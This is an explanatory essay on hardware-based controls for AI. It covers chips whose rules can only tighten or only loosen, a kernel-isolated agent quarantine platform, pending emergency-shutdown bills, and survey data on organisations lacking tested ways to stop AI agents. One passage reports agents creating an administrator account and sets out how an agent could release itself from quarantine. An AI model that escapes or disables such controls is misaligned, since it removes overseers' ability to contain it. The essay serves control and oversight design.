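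In a softer design, the chip returns to a restrictive baseline when the rules expire, instead of locking. This baseline always permits small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no later majority could take those computations away. They think early versions of the technology would struggle to support it.

They also suggest that certain approved work, such as running a model that authorities have confirmed to be safe, might be allowed irrevocably. That would protect users from political interference, but it would be a mistake for any model that might later need restricting. If someone found a hidden fault after the approval, nobody could use the chips to stop the model.

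### Rules that may only loosen

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet under which the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. Let Rₙ be the set of computations that the chip allows after n updates. The ratchet requires Rₙ ⊆ Rₙ₊₁, the reverse of the tighten-only condition Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ Rₙ for the emergency controls discussed so far. By the same induction as before, R₀ ⊆ Rₙ, so a buyer never loses a computation that the chip allowed on the day of purchase.

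The main reason for the ratchet is to assure owners that a later update will not make their chips report to a foreign government or stop doing useful work. It is also comparatively easy to build. If the manufacturer never forces an update, owners will install only those that benefit them, which has much the same effect.

Aarne and Petrie can imagine one situation that would suit chips that refuse all large computations by default. A major incident might convince governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leave them unsure how dangerous. They could then start with these chips and add exceptions as they learned which computations were safe. At first almost all the world's computing power would still be in older, unrestricted chips, so the new ones could go into a few data centers that run approved models and spread as the rules loosened.

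Aarne and Petrie conclude that a ratchet would be unreasonable in many other cases. Governments often want to begin with permissive rules and tighten them when evidence of a danger appears, which a ratchet forbids. A ratchet also prevents anyone from forcing owners to repair a security flaw or from adding a new kind of control later. As developers find more efficient methods, a computation small enough to be permitted from the start may become dangerous.

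The last group of objections is decisive for emergency use. A ratchet makes every mistaken loosening permanent. If each of ten exceptions has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, there is about a 40% chance of at least one permanent mistake. A government that used such chips would need another way to restrict a model quickly, such as an order to the company that runs it.

### Quarantine from separate hardware

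Hardware can also restrict a single agent instead of a whole chip. NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28, 2026. Blycha and colleagues say the platform confines each agent to a sandbox that the operating system's kernel isolates, and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The quarantine command comes from separate hardware, so an agent that took over its own machine would not automatically control that command.

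The release command needs the same separation. In July, OpenAI's agents created an administrator account. If an administrator on the agent's own machine could end a quarantine, an agent that did the same could release itself, even if NVIDIA had protected the quarantine command well. Before relying on the platform, a company should find out who can release an agent and from which machine, then try to release one from inside the sandbox.

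### No trial in an emergency

Neither H.R. 9917 nor Kennedy's bill is law, so no official or company has used either in an emergency. The order that took Fable and Mythos offline in June relied on export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes. The rule-enforcing chips are proposals, and no group of states has tried to agree on an update under time pressure.

A reader can find a missing expiry date or conflicting definitions in a text, but can't tell from it whether a secretary would answer a petition within five days, whether a company could find every running copy of its model, or whether the backup could carry the load. Surveys suggest that many organizations don't know these things about their own systems either. In July, according to ITPro, the software company Kiteworks reported that 79% of the organizations in its survey of 459 security and compliance professionals had no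 tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% it had forecast.

H.R. 9917 would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their models, but it provides for an audit only after an emergency order. The department could add regular drills through its annual rules. In a drill, a company would restrict a model for some of its customers, move them to the backup and later bring them back. The department would time each step and record who approved the return.
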